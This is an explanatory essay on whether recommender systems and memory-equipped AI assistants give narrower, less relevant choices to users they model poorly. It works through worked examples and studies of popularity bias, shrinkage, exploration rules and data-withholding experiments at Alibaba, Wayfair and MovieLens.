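# Do personalized AI systems give narrower choices to the people they model poorly?

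## What counts as a poorly modeled user, and what counts as a narrower choice?

A personalized system chooses what to show each person by predicting what that person wants. Streaming services, online shops and social media feeds do this with recommender systems, programs that rank items for each user. Language-model assistants (chatbots and agents built on large language models) do it when they tailor their advice to stored information about the user.

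A longtime Netflix user's home page reflects what she has watched and rated and what members with similar tastes enjoyed. A new member who skips the optional step of picking a few favorites starts with "a diverse and popular set of titles", and Netflix then bases its recommendations on what that member watches.

The newcomer's list may be as long as a well-modeled user's and more varied, and he can search the whole catalog. But his list probably lacks titles that he in particular would want. Whether he is worse off depends on what one counts in his option set, which is everything a system shows a user, suggests or allows at one time.

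### How the systems predict

Most recommenders rely at least partly on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from other people's behavior. For films, the data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, mostly blank because no one person has seen most films. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. User-based filtering finds people whose rows resemble yours and suggests what they liked. Item-based filtering suggests films similar to the ones you liked, and two films can count as similar just because the same people tend to like both.

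A later method, matrix factorization, summarizes the table by giving every user and every film a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. Suppose a film scores 0.9 on something like "documentary" and 0.1 on something like "comedy", and a user scores 1 and 0.2. The prediction is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The system learns these numbers from all users' data together, so it can describe one user's taste only in terms drawn from everyone's data. Newer recommenders use deep learning and model the order in which people watch things, but they also learn from past behavior.

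Content-based filtering compares a title's genre, cast or director with what a person has already watched, so it needs no data from other viewers. Most large platforms now combine it with collaborative filtering, according to Quartz.

Collaborative filtering tends to recommend popular items because they generate the most data, and each time the system shows one, some people pick it and add to the data in its favor. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend widely liked items more than a user's own tastes warrant. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 123 papers and found that some authors count only this excess as bias, while others count any emphasis on popular items. The survey also includes an argument for starting new users with popular items, which they have probably heard of and so can rate. These ratings carry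 little information, since most people like popular items. A system can also err in the other direction by recommending items so obscure that people lose interest.

An AI assistant always has the current message, and it may also have stored memory. In April 2024 ChatGPT gained a list of saved memories, which it added to mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember something. Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a version that revises old memories as time passes. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also use custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It can list its sources under a reply, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the list may leave out some of what shaped the answer. Assistants may also infer traits the user never mentioned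 from a name, a dialect or a choice of topic.

### Three ways to be modeled poorly

A poorly modeled user is a person whose wants the system predicts badly. One cause is too little data. A cold-start user is someone the system has little or no history for, such as a new Netflix member, whose row in the table of users and films is empty. Zhang and colleagues separate people with no recorded interactions from people with fewer than some number *k*. Researchers choose *k* themselves, so the same person may count as a cold-start user in one study but not in another.

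Another cause is poor fit. An atypical user has a full row, but hardly any other user's row is similar. Researchers call such people grey sheep, and *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) lists them as a severe problem for any method that works by finding similar users. In the film ratings studied in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), one group of users mainly liked less popular films, but item-based collaborative filtering filled their lists entirely with films from the most popular category, as a bestseller chart would have. That method is old, and later sections cover better ones.

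Poor fit and thin data can produce the same bad list, as *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out, so they are easy to confuse. But the users a system fits poorly are often not the ones it has little data on. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) divides the users of three services (Gowalla, Yelp and Amazon's bookstore) at the median, once by how active they were and once by how popular their choices were. Roughly a quarter were both very active and fond of unpopular items, and they were not newcomers, since they produced 38.5% to 44.5% of all recorded interactions. However, a taste for unpopular items does not prove that a system predicts someone badly, and some of these users may get excellent lists.

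The remaining cause is misreading, where the system draws a wrong conclusion from a cue. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. The simulated user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a particular group. To find out what a model had inferred about the user, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a user's trait from the model's internal activity. When the user stated a gender at the start and then brought up interests stereotypical of another, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama 3.1 8B up to 38.6% of the time.

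A user would have trouble noticing this. When the user had stated no trait and asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The inference appeared indirectly. After a chat full of stereotypically Asian topics, for example, Llama wrote a story about a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop.

Those models are small and now old. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small Qwen3-8B. They gave each model 25 films or songs from a real person's history and asked for recommendations, then repeated the request with one true sentence about the person's gender, age or both. They scored the difference between two lists, with 0 meaning identical. Rewording the request alone produced average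 differences of 0.45 to 0.61, so the lists were already unstable. The sentence about identity added only 0.03 to 0.08, but for every model, with both films and songs, the lists moved toward items especially popular with the person's group. Because the sentence was true, any misreading came from inferring the person's tastes from the group's, which may do no harm to someone whose tastes are typical for her age.

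One person can have all three problems at once. A new member may have rare tastes and write in a dialect.

### Five senses of "narrower"

The literature sometimes conflates causes and outcomes. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) found that authors sometimes use "cold start," "diversity" and "long tail" interchangeably, although cold start is a shortage of data and diversity is a property of a list. "Narrower" also has at least five meanings that should be treated separately.

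The simplest way a choice can be narrower is that it offers fewer items. In recommenders, the number of items seldom varies from person to person, because the designers usually fix the length of the list in advance. It can vary more with an assistant, which might name two restaurants for one person and twelve for another.

A list can also have less variety, which is how much its items differ from one another, or fewer relevant options, which are the items this user would in fact want. These two can pull in opposite directions. Here are three lists for someone who wants documentaries and nothing else:

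| List | Titles | Pairs of titles that differ in genre | Titles this viewer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten documentaries | 10 | 0 of 45 | 10 |
| Five documentaries, five thrillers | 10 | 25 of 45 | 5 |
| One title from each of ten genres, documentary included | 10 | 45 of 45 | 1 |

The list with no variety serves the documentary lover best, but a researcher who measured only variety would report that this viewer had the narrowest choice. For someone who will happily watch anything, all three lists score ten in the last column, and variety might be worth having for its own sake.

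Another measure, reachability, concerns what a person could get the system to offer. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) count an item as reachable if some change the user is allowed to make to their ratings would lead the system to recommend it. The change might be a new score for an old film or a reaction to something on the current list. A user's "recourse" is the percentage of unseen items they can reach. Two people with identical lists can have different recourse. If the documentary lover has children and starts to want cartoons, it matters a good deal whether rating a few will bring more.

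Finally, a system can steer a person away from an option, by advice or by refusing to help. OpenAI published two ChatGPT replies to a user with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT offered the beach island of Sentosa as one way to spend the third day. With memory of the user's interest in wildlife photography, it built a day around a bird park and a night safari and said to skip Sentosa "unless you specifically want beach/resort stuff". That is good advice if the memory is right, but it also narrows the user's options, and a user whose stored memory was wrong would get the same confident advice.

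In an example from the same announcement, a user who has returned from Singapore to California asks for take-out that is still open. Using an outdated memory, ChatGPT lists five late-night choices in Singapore, including McDonald's, dim sum and several places for prata, a flatbread. The choices are fairly varied, but the user can't get food from any of them. The reply that uses an up-to-date memory also has five items.

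### The claim as a chain

The claim being tested is that when a system models a person poorly, it is therefore uncertain about what they want, and this uncertainty leaves them with fewer options.

Personalized systems could plausibly give narrower choices to people they model poorly, because a popular title is a safe recommendation when there is little evidence about someone's tastes. Statisticians have good reasons to use shrinkage, which pulls an estimate about one person toward the population average when data are scarce. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who were all Netflix employees during the work, put the idea into an economic model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. In the model, the recommender shows a viewer's best title when it can identify it, and a hit when the signal is too weak.

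The paper pairs its model with an experiment on about 8.6 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received every improvement that Netflix released. The improvements made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated on a few titles and raised viewing hours by 0.37%. Both changes are what one would expect if better signals replace a default of recommending popular titles. But the gains went mostly to moderately popular titles, and the most obscure ones saw little change. Concentration is also measured across the whole audience, so it would be high if everyone received the same list, even a varied one. And although weak signals cause the concentration in the model, the experiment did not measure how uncertain the recommender was about any particular viewer.

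In most studies, researchers can see that a person has little history or rare tastes, and they can see the resulting list, but they rarely observe how uncertain the system was about that person. Popular items on a newcomer's page might come from that uncertainty, but they might equally come from training that rewards success with the average user, or from a rule the company wrote for new accounts.

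Uncertainty can also hurt a minority when the system is equally uncertain about everyone. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) describes a system that serves a majority and a minority with different favorite items, and that has only a noisy measure of who belongs to which group. If the minority is 100 people out of 1,000 and the measurements are pure noise, the best guess for everyone is the majority's item, and no one in the minority gets their favorite. If the noise is bell-shaped and equally large for both groups, fewer than 100 people get the minority's item, and the number falls as the noise grows.

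Uneven noise can reverse this. Suppose the readings flag all 100 minority members and also, by mistake, 100 people from the majority. A flagged person is then equally likely to belong to either group, so the system loses nothing by showing all 200 the minority's item. Every minority member gets the right item, and 100 majority members get the wrong one. Haupt proves that the number shown this item cannot exceed 200. Haupt also states that symmetric noise always keeps the number at or below 100, which is too strong. For example, a yes-or-no reading that is right 95% of the time for both groups flags 95 minority members and 45 others. Most flagged people belong to the minority, so the system shows all 140 the minority's item.

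Prediction uncertainty is how spread out a system's predictions about a person are, while error is how far those predictions are from the truth. Suppose two systems each recommend ten titles to the documentary lover. One gives documentaries and comedies equal probability, so it can show five of each. The other gives comedies a 95% probability and shows ten of them. The second system is much less uncertain, but its list is less varied and less relevant. The stale take-out reply made the same kind of error. It opened with the local time in Singapore, to the minute, and showed no doubt about the user's location. A slightly less certain system might have asked where the user was.

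## Does uncertainty by itself make a system offer less?

Whether uncertainty makes a system offer less depends on what the system maximizes. Given the same uncertain estimate of a new user's tastes, one rule fills the list with dramas and another mixes three genres. Under some rules, the system is more likely to recommend a film if it is unsure the user will like it, and under others it is less likely to.

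Uncertainty nearly always means the user gets fewer relevant options. If a system can't tell which of several film genres a person wants, it has to guess one or spread the list over all of them, and some of its recommendations will probably be films the person doesn't want.

### Total value or best item

People rarely use everything on a list. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) build a model on this fact in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*. In the model, each user wants exactly one type of item, and the system has only a probability that the user wants each type. Items of the wrong type are worth nothing, while those of the right type vary in value, and the system can't predict which ones are good. Its designers can have it maximize either the expected total value of the list or the expected value of the list's best item.

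Suppose a streaming service is choosing a list of ten films for a new member. From other members' viewing, it estimates a probability of 0.5 that he wants drama, 0.3 that he wants comedy and 0.2 that he wants documentaries. The values of films in the genre he wants follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most are mediocre and a few are excellent.

Under the total-value rule, each drama adds 0.5, each comedy 0.3 and each documentary 0.2. These numbers don't change as the list fills up, so the tenth drama still adds more than the first comedy would, and the newcomer gets ten dramas.

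Under the best-item rule, each additional film from the same genre adds less than the one before. If *a* films on the list belong to the wanted genre, the best of them has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*. The second drama therefore adds only 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 from the first comedy. The third drama adds 0.17, less than the 0.2 from the first documentary. The full list of ten has five dramas, three comedies and two documentaries.

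The table gives the expected value of the best film on each list. The last column is for a viewer whose genre the system knows.

| Genre the viewer wants | Ten dramas | Five dramas, three comedies, two documentaries | Ten films of the wanted genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 2.93 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| Comedy | 0 | 1.83 | 2.93 |
| Documentary | 0 | 1.50 | 2.93 |
| Average over newcomers | 1.46 | 1.99 | 2.93 |

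A newcomer who wants documentaries loses about half the value under the best-item rule and all of it under the total-value rule. But his list is at least as varied as the well-modeled documentary lover's, which has only one genre. Uncertainty makes the list more varied under the best-item rule, while under the total-value rule it affects only whether the list's single genre is the one he wants.

According to Peng and colleagues, common accuracy measures work like the total-value rule because they count every recommended item a user would like, even if the user has time for only a few.

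The same arithmetic applies to a familiar user with mixed tastes. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, written at Netflix, Steck (2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If a system has only these shares to go on, it will be right 70% of the time if it always guesses romance, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%) if it guesses each genre in proportion. A system that maximizes accuracy will therefore recommend only romances.

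Knowing more about individual films may not help. Steck estimated from a large public set of film ratings that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to attract a viewer as the tenth. This user is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to pick romance as action, so even the tenth romance outranks the best action film.

Steck's remedy is a calibrated list, which would have seven romances and three action films. An algorithm builds it one film at a time, weighing each film's predicted score against a penalty for straying from the user's past mix of genres. The penalty especially protects small interests, because it is larger for cutting a genre from 2% to 1% of the list than for cutting one from 50% to 49%. Steck also suggests blending in either the average mix of all users or equal shares of every genre. A newcomer has no past mix, so the algorithm would aim only for whichever of these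 was added. In the streaming example, the average mix gives 5, 3 and 2 again, the same list as the best-item rule.

That match depends on the exponential distribution. If a few films are vastly better than the rest, the next drama might always be the masterpiece, so dramas stay worth adding. If a film either pleases the viewer or doesn't, a second success adds nothing and the rule soon moves on to other genres. Peng and colleagues work out the shares for very long lists, and the same method gives the ten-place lists here:

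| How the values of wanted films vary | Ten places (drama, comedy, documentary) | Very long list |
|---|---|---|
| Each film pleases or doesn't, with a 40% chance | 4, 3, 3 | equal thirds |
| Exponential | 5, 3, 2 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto with exponent 2) | 7, 2, 1 | 65.8%, 23.7%, 10.5% |

The best-item rule can also fill a short list with a single genre. Suppose a film of the wanted genre has only a 5% chance of pleasing the viewer. The tenth drama matters only if the first nine fail, which happens 63% of the time for someone who wants drama. It therefore adds 0.5 × 0.63 × 0.05 = 0.0158, slightly more than the 0.0150 from the first comedy, so the newcomer gets ten dramas.

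Low success rates are realistic for recommenders. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them on Amazon and Yelp data in *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation*. The best one included the user's actual next choice in its top ten only 5% to 16% of the time, although users might also have liked other items on those lists.

In very long lists, a low success rate has the opposite effect. Peng and colleagues point out that grocery stores give more space to ice cream than to milk, although more shoppers want milk. Shoppers will accept nearly any milk but are particular about ice cream, so a store needs many kinds of ice cream to satisfy them.

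### Shrinkage

Before a user has made any choices, a system's estimate of their preferences comes entirely from its starting estimate, or prior, as *Agentic-Priors* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule. The strength of shrinkage toward the prior determines how quickly the user's own choices displace it.

Suppose the streaming service gives its prior the weight of ten observations, as if the newcomer had already watched five dramas, three comedies and two documentaries. The probabilities now represent how often he will want each genre, so watching one documentary doesn't establish his taste. After he has watched *d* documentaries and nothing else, the estimate for documentaries is (2 + *d*)/(10 + *d*) and the estimate for drama is 5/(10 + *d*). They tie after three documentaries. After the fourth, documentaries lead by 6/14 to 5/14, and a total-value list switches from ten dramas to ten documentaries.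 A documentary lover therefore has to watch four documentaries before he gets the right list, while a drama lover gets it before watching anything.

The documentary lover also has to find those four films himself, because his list has ten dramas and no documentaries. Under the best-item rule, his list includes two documentaries from the start and four after he has watched four.

Shrinkage is still good statistics because it lowers the average error. *To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) places users and films along a line, with most users near the middle. The system takes one noisy reading of each user's position and recommends the film nearest its estimate. If tastes and noise both have a variance of 1 and the catalog is unlimited, the expected squared distance between user and film is 1 for every user without shrinkage. Shrinkage halves each reading's distance from the middle,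 which lowers the average squared error to 0.5.

But the gains go to people near the center. The figure falls to 0.25 for someone at the center and rises to 2.5 for someone three standard deviations away. About 8% of users would be better off without shrinkage. Shrinkage also reduces the variance of the recommended films from 2 to 0.5. Economists' noisy-signal models of discrimination use the same formula.

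Averaging can also make a service underestimate how much newcomers lose from a poor recommendation. Suppose half the members value film A at 0.9 and film B at 0.1, the other half have the reverse tastes, and everyone values film C at 0.2. The service estimates a newcomer's values as the averages, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. If it must give every film some exposure, a known member shown C instead of their favorite loses 0.7, but a newcomer appears to lose only 0.3. The service therefore shows C to the newcomer, who actually loses 0.7 too.

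Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) prove in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* that such exposure rules can deprive newcomers of nearly all the value they could have had, while a system without the rules can limit the loss to half. They then built a recommender for research papers and hid the histories of 10% of its users. The exposure rules did not increase the average loss from poor estimates, but that was because the worst-off newcomers were already doing badly without the rules.

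### Exploring and playing safe

The rules so far average over the uncertainty, but others depend on its size. For example, a system might estimate a member's liking for dramas at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and for documentaries at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Ranking by the estimates alone puts dramas first.

An upper confidence bound rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each genre's estimate. With a margin of two standard deviations, documentaries score 0.7 and dramas 0.6, so the member sees a documentary. Thompson sampling draws a random value from each genre's distribution and shows the genre with the higher draw. Here, that would be documentaries about 26% of the time. Under both rules, the system sometimes shows genres whose appeal is uncertain and learns from the member's reaction.

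Exploration can make recommendations less relevant. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) reports a simulation with 300 users and 20,000 items in which exploration cut the similarity of items within a list from 0.34 to 0.26 in the best case, but standard collaborative filtering produced substantially more relevant lists. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) describes a similar short-term loss but also cites evidence that exploring users' interests makes them more satisfied in the long run.

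Companies can choose how much to explore. Zhao and Zhao (2026), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, note in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* that Thompson sampling often starts each new item with an assumed 50% chance of success, which can give weak items too many trials. Their method instead sets the chance that a new item will beat the current favorite, and they tested it on a system that picks thumbnails for millions of users. This kind of exploration is mainly for learning about new items, though, and a new user may benefit only incidentally.

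A company that maximizes engagement may not want to explore at all. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a system that shows two items per visit, and the user picks one or neither. Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to everyone, while a niche item is worth 9 to one user in ten and −1 to the rest. With two popular items, users pick something on 84% of visits. Replacing one with a niche item raises this to nearly 100% for the niche item's fans but lowers it to 76% for everyone else, so the average falls to 78%. The fans enjoy their visits far more, but click counts don't measure that gain.

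If the niche group is small enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never shows niche items. Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one item of each kind and dropping the niche item if the user's choices make a niche taste look less likely than it did at the start. For a company that values each visit 99% as much as the one before, this approach lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%, but the loss of engagement is 10.6% for a company that cares only about the current visit.

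Cautious rules subtract the margin instead of adding it. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) ranks lists by a lower confidence bound, because a list with a high but very uncertain estimate may turn out to be bad. In the example above, this gives dramas a score of 0.4 and documentaries 0.1. Even if the estimate for documentaries rose to 0.6, above the estimate for dramas, their lower bound would be 0.3, so the member would still see dramas.

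Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate is likely to keep newcomers on popular titles, since most people like them and their appeal is easier to predict. But if every estimate is equally uncertain, the margin is the same for each and the ranking doesn't change. Systems can also recommend popular titles for other reasons. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that Netflix has mixed some unpersonalized popularity into its personalized rankings.

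Caution can also help users by sparing them bad recommendations. In a test with film ratings, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) scores each recommended film as its rating minus 3 and each withheld film as 0. A film with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1 has an expected score of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so a rule that maximizes the average score recommends it. A rule that requires a 90% chance of avoiding a negative score withholds it. In the test, maximizing the average earned the highest average score but often recommended films that users rated 1 or 2.

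### Thresholds and abstention

A confidence threshold can shorten a list of recommendations or remove it entirely. Fan and colleagues trained their recommender to give a confidence score with each item. When they cut low-confidence items from the ends of ten-item lists, a larger share of the remaining items were correct. When they rejected low-confidence requests entirely, average ranking quality rose.

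The second result can occur without anyone getting a better list. If 80 users have lists that score 0.20 and 20 have lists that score 0.05, the average is 0.17. Rejecting the 20 raises the average to 0.20, but the other 80 get the same lists as before and the 20 get nothing, unless the service has a fallback such as a bestseller list.

Overconfidence can also narrow the options. During standard training, Fan and colleagues' model became overconfident on easy cases, and the number of distinct valid items among its 16 candidates steadily fell. When the researchers gave more weight to hard cases, the number stayed close to 16.

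Filters against unwanted items can also leave users with fewer options. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examines a filter that removes low-scoring items to keep the rate of unwanted recommendations below a set limit. The paper proves that for some data, only an empty list is sure to meet the limit, and proposes replacing items instead of just removing them. Some companies also deliberately restrict users whose age they are unsure of.

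Thresholds offer little protection when a system is confidently wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers that decline to answer their least certain cases. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the groups with the worst results often gained less. In a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, answering only the more confident half of cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a test of recognizing hair color in photos, accuracy for the worst group fell, because the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong about them. A threshold in a personalized system could likewise leave confident mistakes about a misread user in place.

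### Sets that grow with uncertainty

Conformal prediction offers more answers when the model is less certain. Developers take cases with known answers and measure how badly each correct answer fits the model's predictions. They then choose a cutoff that, say, 90% of the correct answers pass. For a new case, the system lists every answer that passes.

A simplified version adds genres, most likely first, until their probabilities total at least 90%. For the newcomer, drama and comedy reach only 80%, so the set also includes documentaries. A viewer with a 95% probability of wanting documentaries gets a set with only that genre.

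Recommenders can use such sets without making lists longer overall. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) describes a method that varies list size with the situation. On two public datasets, the method's lists were more diverse than fixed-length lists and no larger, and it remained competitive on session length.

But more answers don't always help people choose. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (ICLR 2025), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave each of 600 participants one of three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photo shown for one second, identifying it from a short biography, or identifying the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants worked unaided, and others saw a set of likely answers from a model.

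The sets usually helped, but they helped with some groups of people in the photos, biographies and recordings more than others. With ordinary conformal sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 34% for photos of younger people and by 8% for photos of older people. The researchers then adjusted the sets to contain the right answer about equally often for every group, which many researchers had considered the fair approach. With these adjusted sets, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The results for older people were not statistically significant, but the gap between groups widened in all three tasks.

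The adjustment backfired because the model was less accurate for some groups, so their sets had to be larger to include the right answer as often. In the photo task, the largest difference in average set size between age groups grew from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Participants tended to benefit more from small sets, especially sets with a single answer, so Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead. Each of their tasks had one right answer, but someone choosing a film may be happy with any of several, so a longer list might do less harm in that case.

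## What do recommender systems offer people with little history?

Recommender systems usually show popular items to people with little history, and these people want fewer of the items than they would from a personalized list. A 2014 test on film ratings and several later experiments on shopping and podcast services mostly support this. The results on variety are more mixed. On one shopping site, most of the generic page came from two product categories, while on Spotify a generic list seems to have led people to more varied listening than a personalized one.

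### Hiding people's film ratings

For years the film site MovieLens made newcomers rate 15 films before it personalized anything. In *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users*, Kluver and Konstan (2014) tested how three common algorithms performed with fewer ratings. They used a public set of ratings from people who had each rated at least 20 films. They gave the algorithms 1 to 19 ratings from each test user and kept the rest to check the results. Their eleven measures covered how accurate the predictions were, how much users liked the recommended films, and how popular and varied those films were.

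The researchers compared each algorithm with two simple averages. One predicts that everyone will give a film its average rating. The other adjusts for how generously the user rates, so someone who rates films a star below average gets predictions a star lower. That adjustment makes the predictions more accurate, but it doesn't change the order of the films, so both averages recommend the same list to everyone.

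| Algorithm | Ratings needed to beat the averages at predicting and ranking | Ratings needed to recommend better films |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based filtering | more than 19 | more than 19 |
| User-based filtering | 9 | could not be measured |
| Matrix factorization | 4 | 2 |

Item-based filtering, the worst performer, needed at least 13 ratings to predict more accurately than the plain averages, Kluver wrote in a blog post for GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens. Even with 19 ratings, its predictions and recommendations were worse than those of the adjusted average. A newcomer who rated all 15 required films would therefore have done better with the generic list than with item-based filtering. Kluver and Konstan advised using an average for anyone with fewer than four ratings.

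User-based filtering failed differently. Its predictions were good, but it recommended films that hardly anyone had seen. The researchers could score a recommended film only if the user had rated it in the hidden data. Too few users had, so the researchers couldn't tell whether users would have liked these films.

Small samples may explain the obscure lists. Suppose only one similar user has seen a little-known film and gave it 5 stars, while 200 similar users gave a hit an average of 4.4. A plain average ranks the little-known film first. If the system adds five imaginary ratings of 3.6 to each film, the little-known film's average drops to 3.83 and the hit's only to 4.38, so the hit ranks first. This is shrinkage applied to films instead of people, and here it favors the popular film.

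Matrix factorization did best overall, but its recommendations were the least personalized of the three methods, and Kluver and Konstan wondered whether the films it recommended were too popular. When a user has rated only a few films, the numbers that describe that user probably stay close to their starting values, which would keep the predictions close to each film's average rating.

The same shortage of data produced lists of obscure films with one algorithm and lists of popular films with another. A list of obscure films isn't necessarily varied, since they could all be Westerns. The slides from Kluver and Konstan's talk give results for popularity but none for variety.

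The test probably also overstates how well the algorithms perform. Everyone in the data went on to rate at least 20 films, so it leaves out people who saw a bad first list and quit. For every algorithm, the recommended films that users had rated averaged more than 4 stars, but people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like. Kluver and Konstan considered that average a likely overestimate.

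### Withholding personal data at Alibaba

A company can approximate a newcomer by hiding an existing customer's data from its recommender. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this on the homepage of Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce platform, in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same experiment in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* and described how it worked. On an ordinary day in summer 2019, they randomly divided 555,800 customers into two groups. For one group, the homepage algorithm used demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases as usual. For the other, it could use only product and seller data, so it ranked products by popularity.

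These are the averages from Yuan and colleagues' results, with orders converted to a rate per 1,000 customers:

| | With personal data | Without personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended products seen per customer | 116.9 | 77.9 |
| Of these, furniture and groceries | 15.3 | 65.0 |
| Clicks on recommendations per customer | 5.28 | 0.87 |
| Orders from recommendations per 1,000 customers | 22 | 3 |
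| Orders from search per 1,000 customers | 106 | 114 |

The click rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, which suggests that people wanted far fewer of the products on the page. Different customers also saw much more similar pages. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, the number of different products recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000. The top 1,000 products accounted for almost 90% of what customers saw.

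Furniture and groceries rose from 13% to 83% of the recommended products people saw. These categories included pillows, tableware and garbage bags, which almost anyone might buy. Clothing nearly disappeared, probably because any one garment suits only some customers. A pillow is a safer recommendation when the system can't predict whether a customer wants women's clothes.

The homepage showed far fewer relevant options, but the customers could still search a catalog as large as before, and they made up for some of the loss with extra effort. They looked at about 9% more products through search in categories such as clothing, and their queries became longer and more specific when they were looking for things that had interested them before. Orders from recommendations and search combined fell by about 9%, from 128 to 117 per 1,000 customers. The 81% fall in purchases given in USC Marshall's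 *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a university summary of the study, covers only purchases from homepage recommendations.

According to USC Marshall, browsing and purchases fell most after the change among newer customers, women and people from smaller cities and towns. The larger drop among newer customers is surprising, because they presumably had the least history to lose. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better, perhaps because they already knew what to search for. The first few facts about a customer may also help a recommender much more than later ones.

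The experiment is good evidence that a lack of personal data can make recommendations less relevant, because Alibaba chose at random whose data to withhold. It's weaker evidence about uncertainty, because the researchers didn't measure how unsure the system was about each customer, and the result also depends on Alibaba's decision to fall back on popular items. The best-item rule, which spreads a list over several things the customer might want, could have kept some clothes on the page. Also, a regular customer whose recommendations suddenly get worse for a day may not behave like a newcomer.

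### Personalized rankings against bestsellers

Two other experiments compared personalized rankings with bestseller rankings. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) used a randomized experiment at a large online retailer. Shoppers who saw personalized rankings searched and bought more than those who all saw the same bestseller ranking.

Shoppers who buy more aren't necessarily better off, since a retailer can steer them toward products with high profit margins. Donnelly and colleagues therefore estimated what the algorithm was optimizing for. They found that it gave some weight to profit, but concluded that personalization still substantially increased consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay.

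*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a longer experiment at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, that ran from January 2020 to December 2021 and included 9 million shoppers. One group saw bestseller rankings throughout, and the other saw rankings based on past browsing. In the second group, for example, a shopper who had clicked on blue dining chairs would see more blue chairs near the top on the next visit.

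On a first visit, both groups saw bestsellers, because Wayfair knew nothing about them yet. The order matters because the category has more than 30,000 dining chairs and each page shows 48 products. When Wayfair personalized the ranking, the 50 bestselling chairs had a median position of 74, on the second page, and products from smaller sellers moved up by a median of 241 places. Newcomers could also find these smaller sellers' chairs, but only by scrolling through several pages or using filters.

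Personalization helped shoppers, but much less than it did at Alibaba. Among people looking for dining chairs, it raised the number of purchases by about 2% and had no clear effect on clicks. Shoppers were slightly less likely to use filters, took about 4% fewer days to buy, and were somewhat more likely to buy from the same category again over the following months.

Korganbekova and Zuber also report that shoppers in the personalized group were 10% less likely to return a product, but only if the algorithm had picked it for them. The group as a whole was no less likely to return a purchase. Shoppers chose which chairs to buy, so those who bought personalized picks may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the ranking.

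The gap between Wayfair and Alibaba is probably due largely to what the user had already told the system. A Wayfair shopper who searches for dining chairs has already given the most important information, so their history only helps with details such as color. Alibaba had to choose what to show on its homepage from about two billion listings before the customer had typed anything. A newcomer is therefore likely to lose much more on an open-ended feed than on a page of search results.

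Someone can also become a newcomer again without knowing it. Wayfair uses cookies, small files stored in the browser, to recognize shoppers who aren't logged in. Apple's Safari browser may delete these files after seven days of inactivity, and the median gap between visits by dining chair shoppers was eight days. Wayfair never recognized about 24% of these shoppers.

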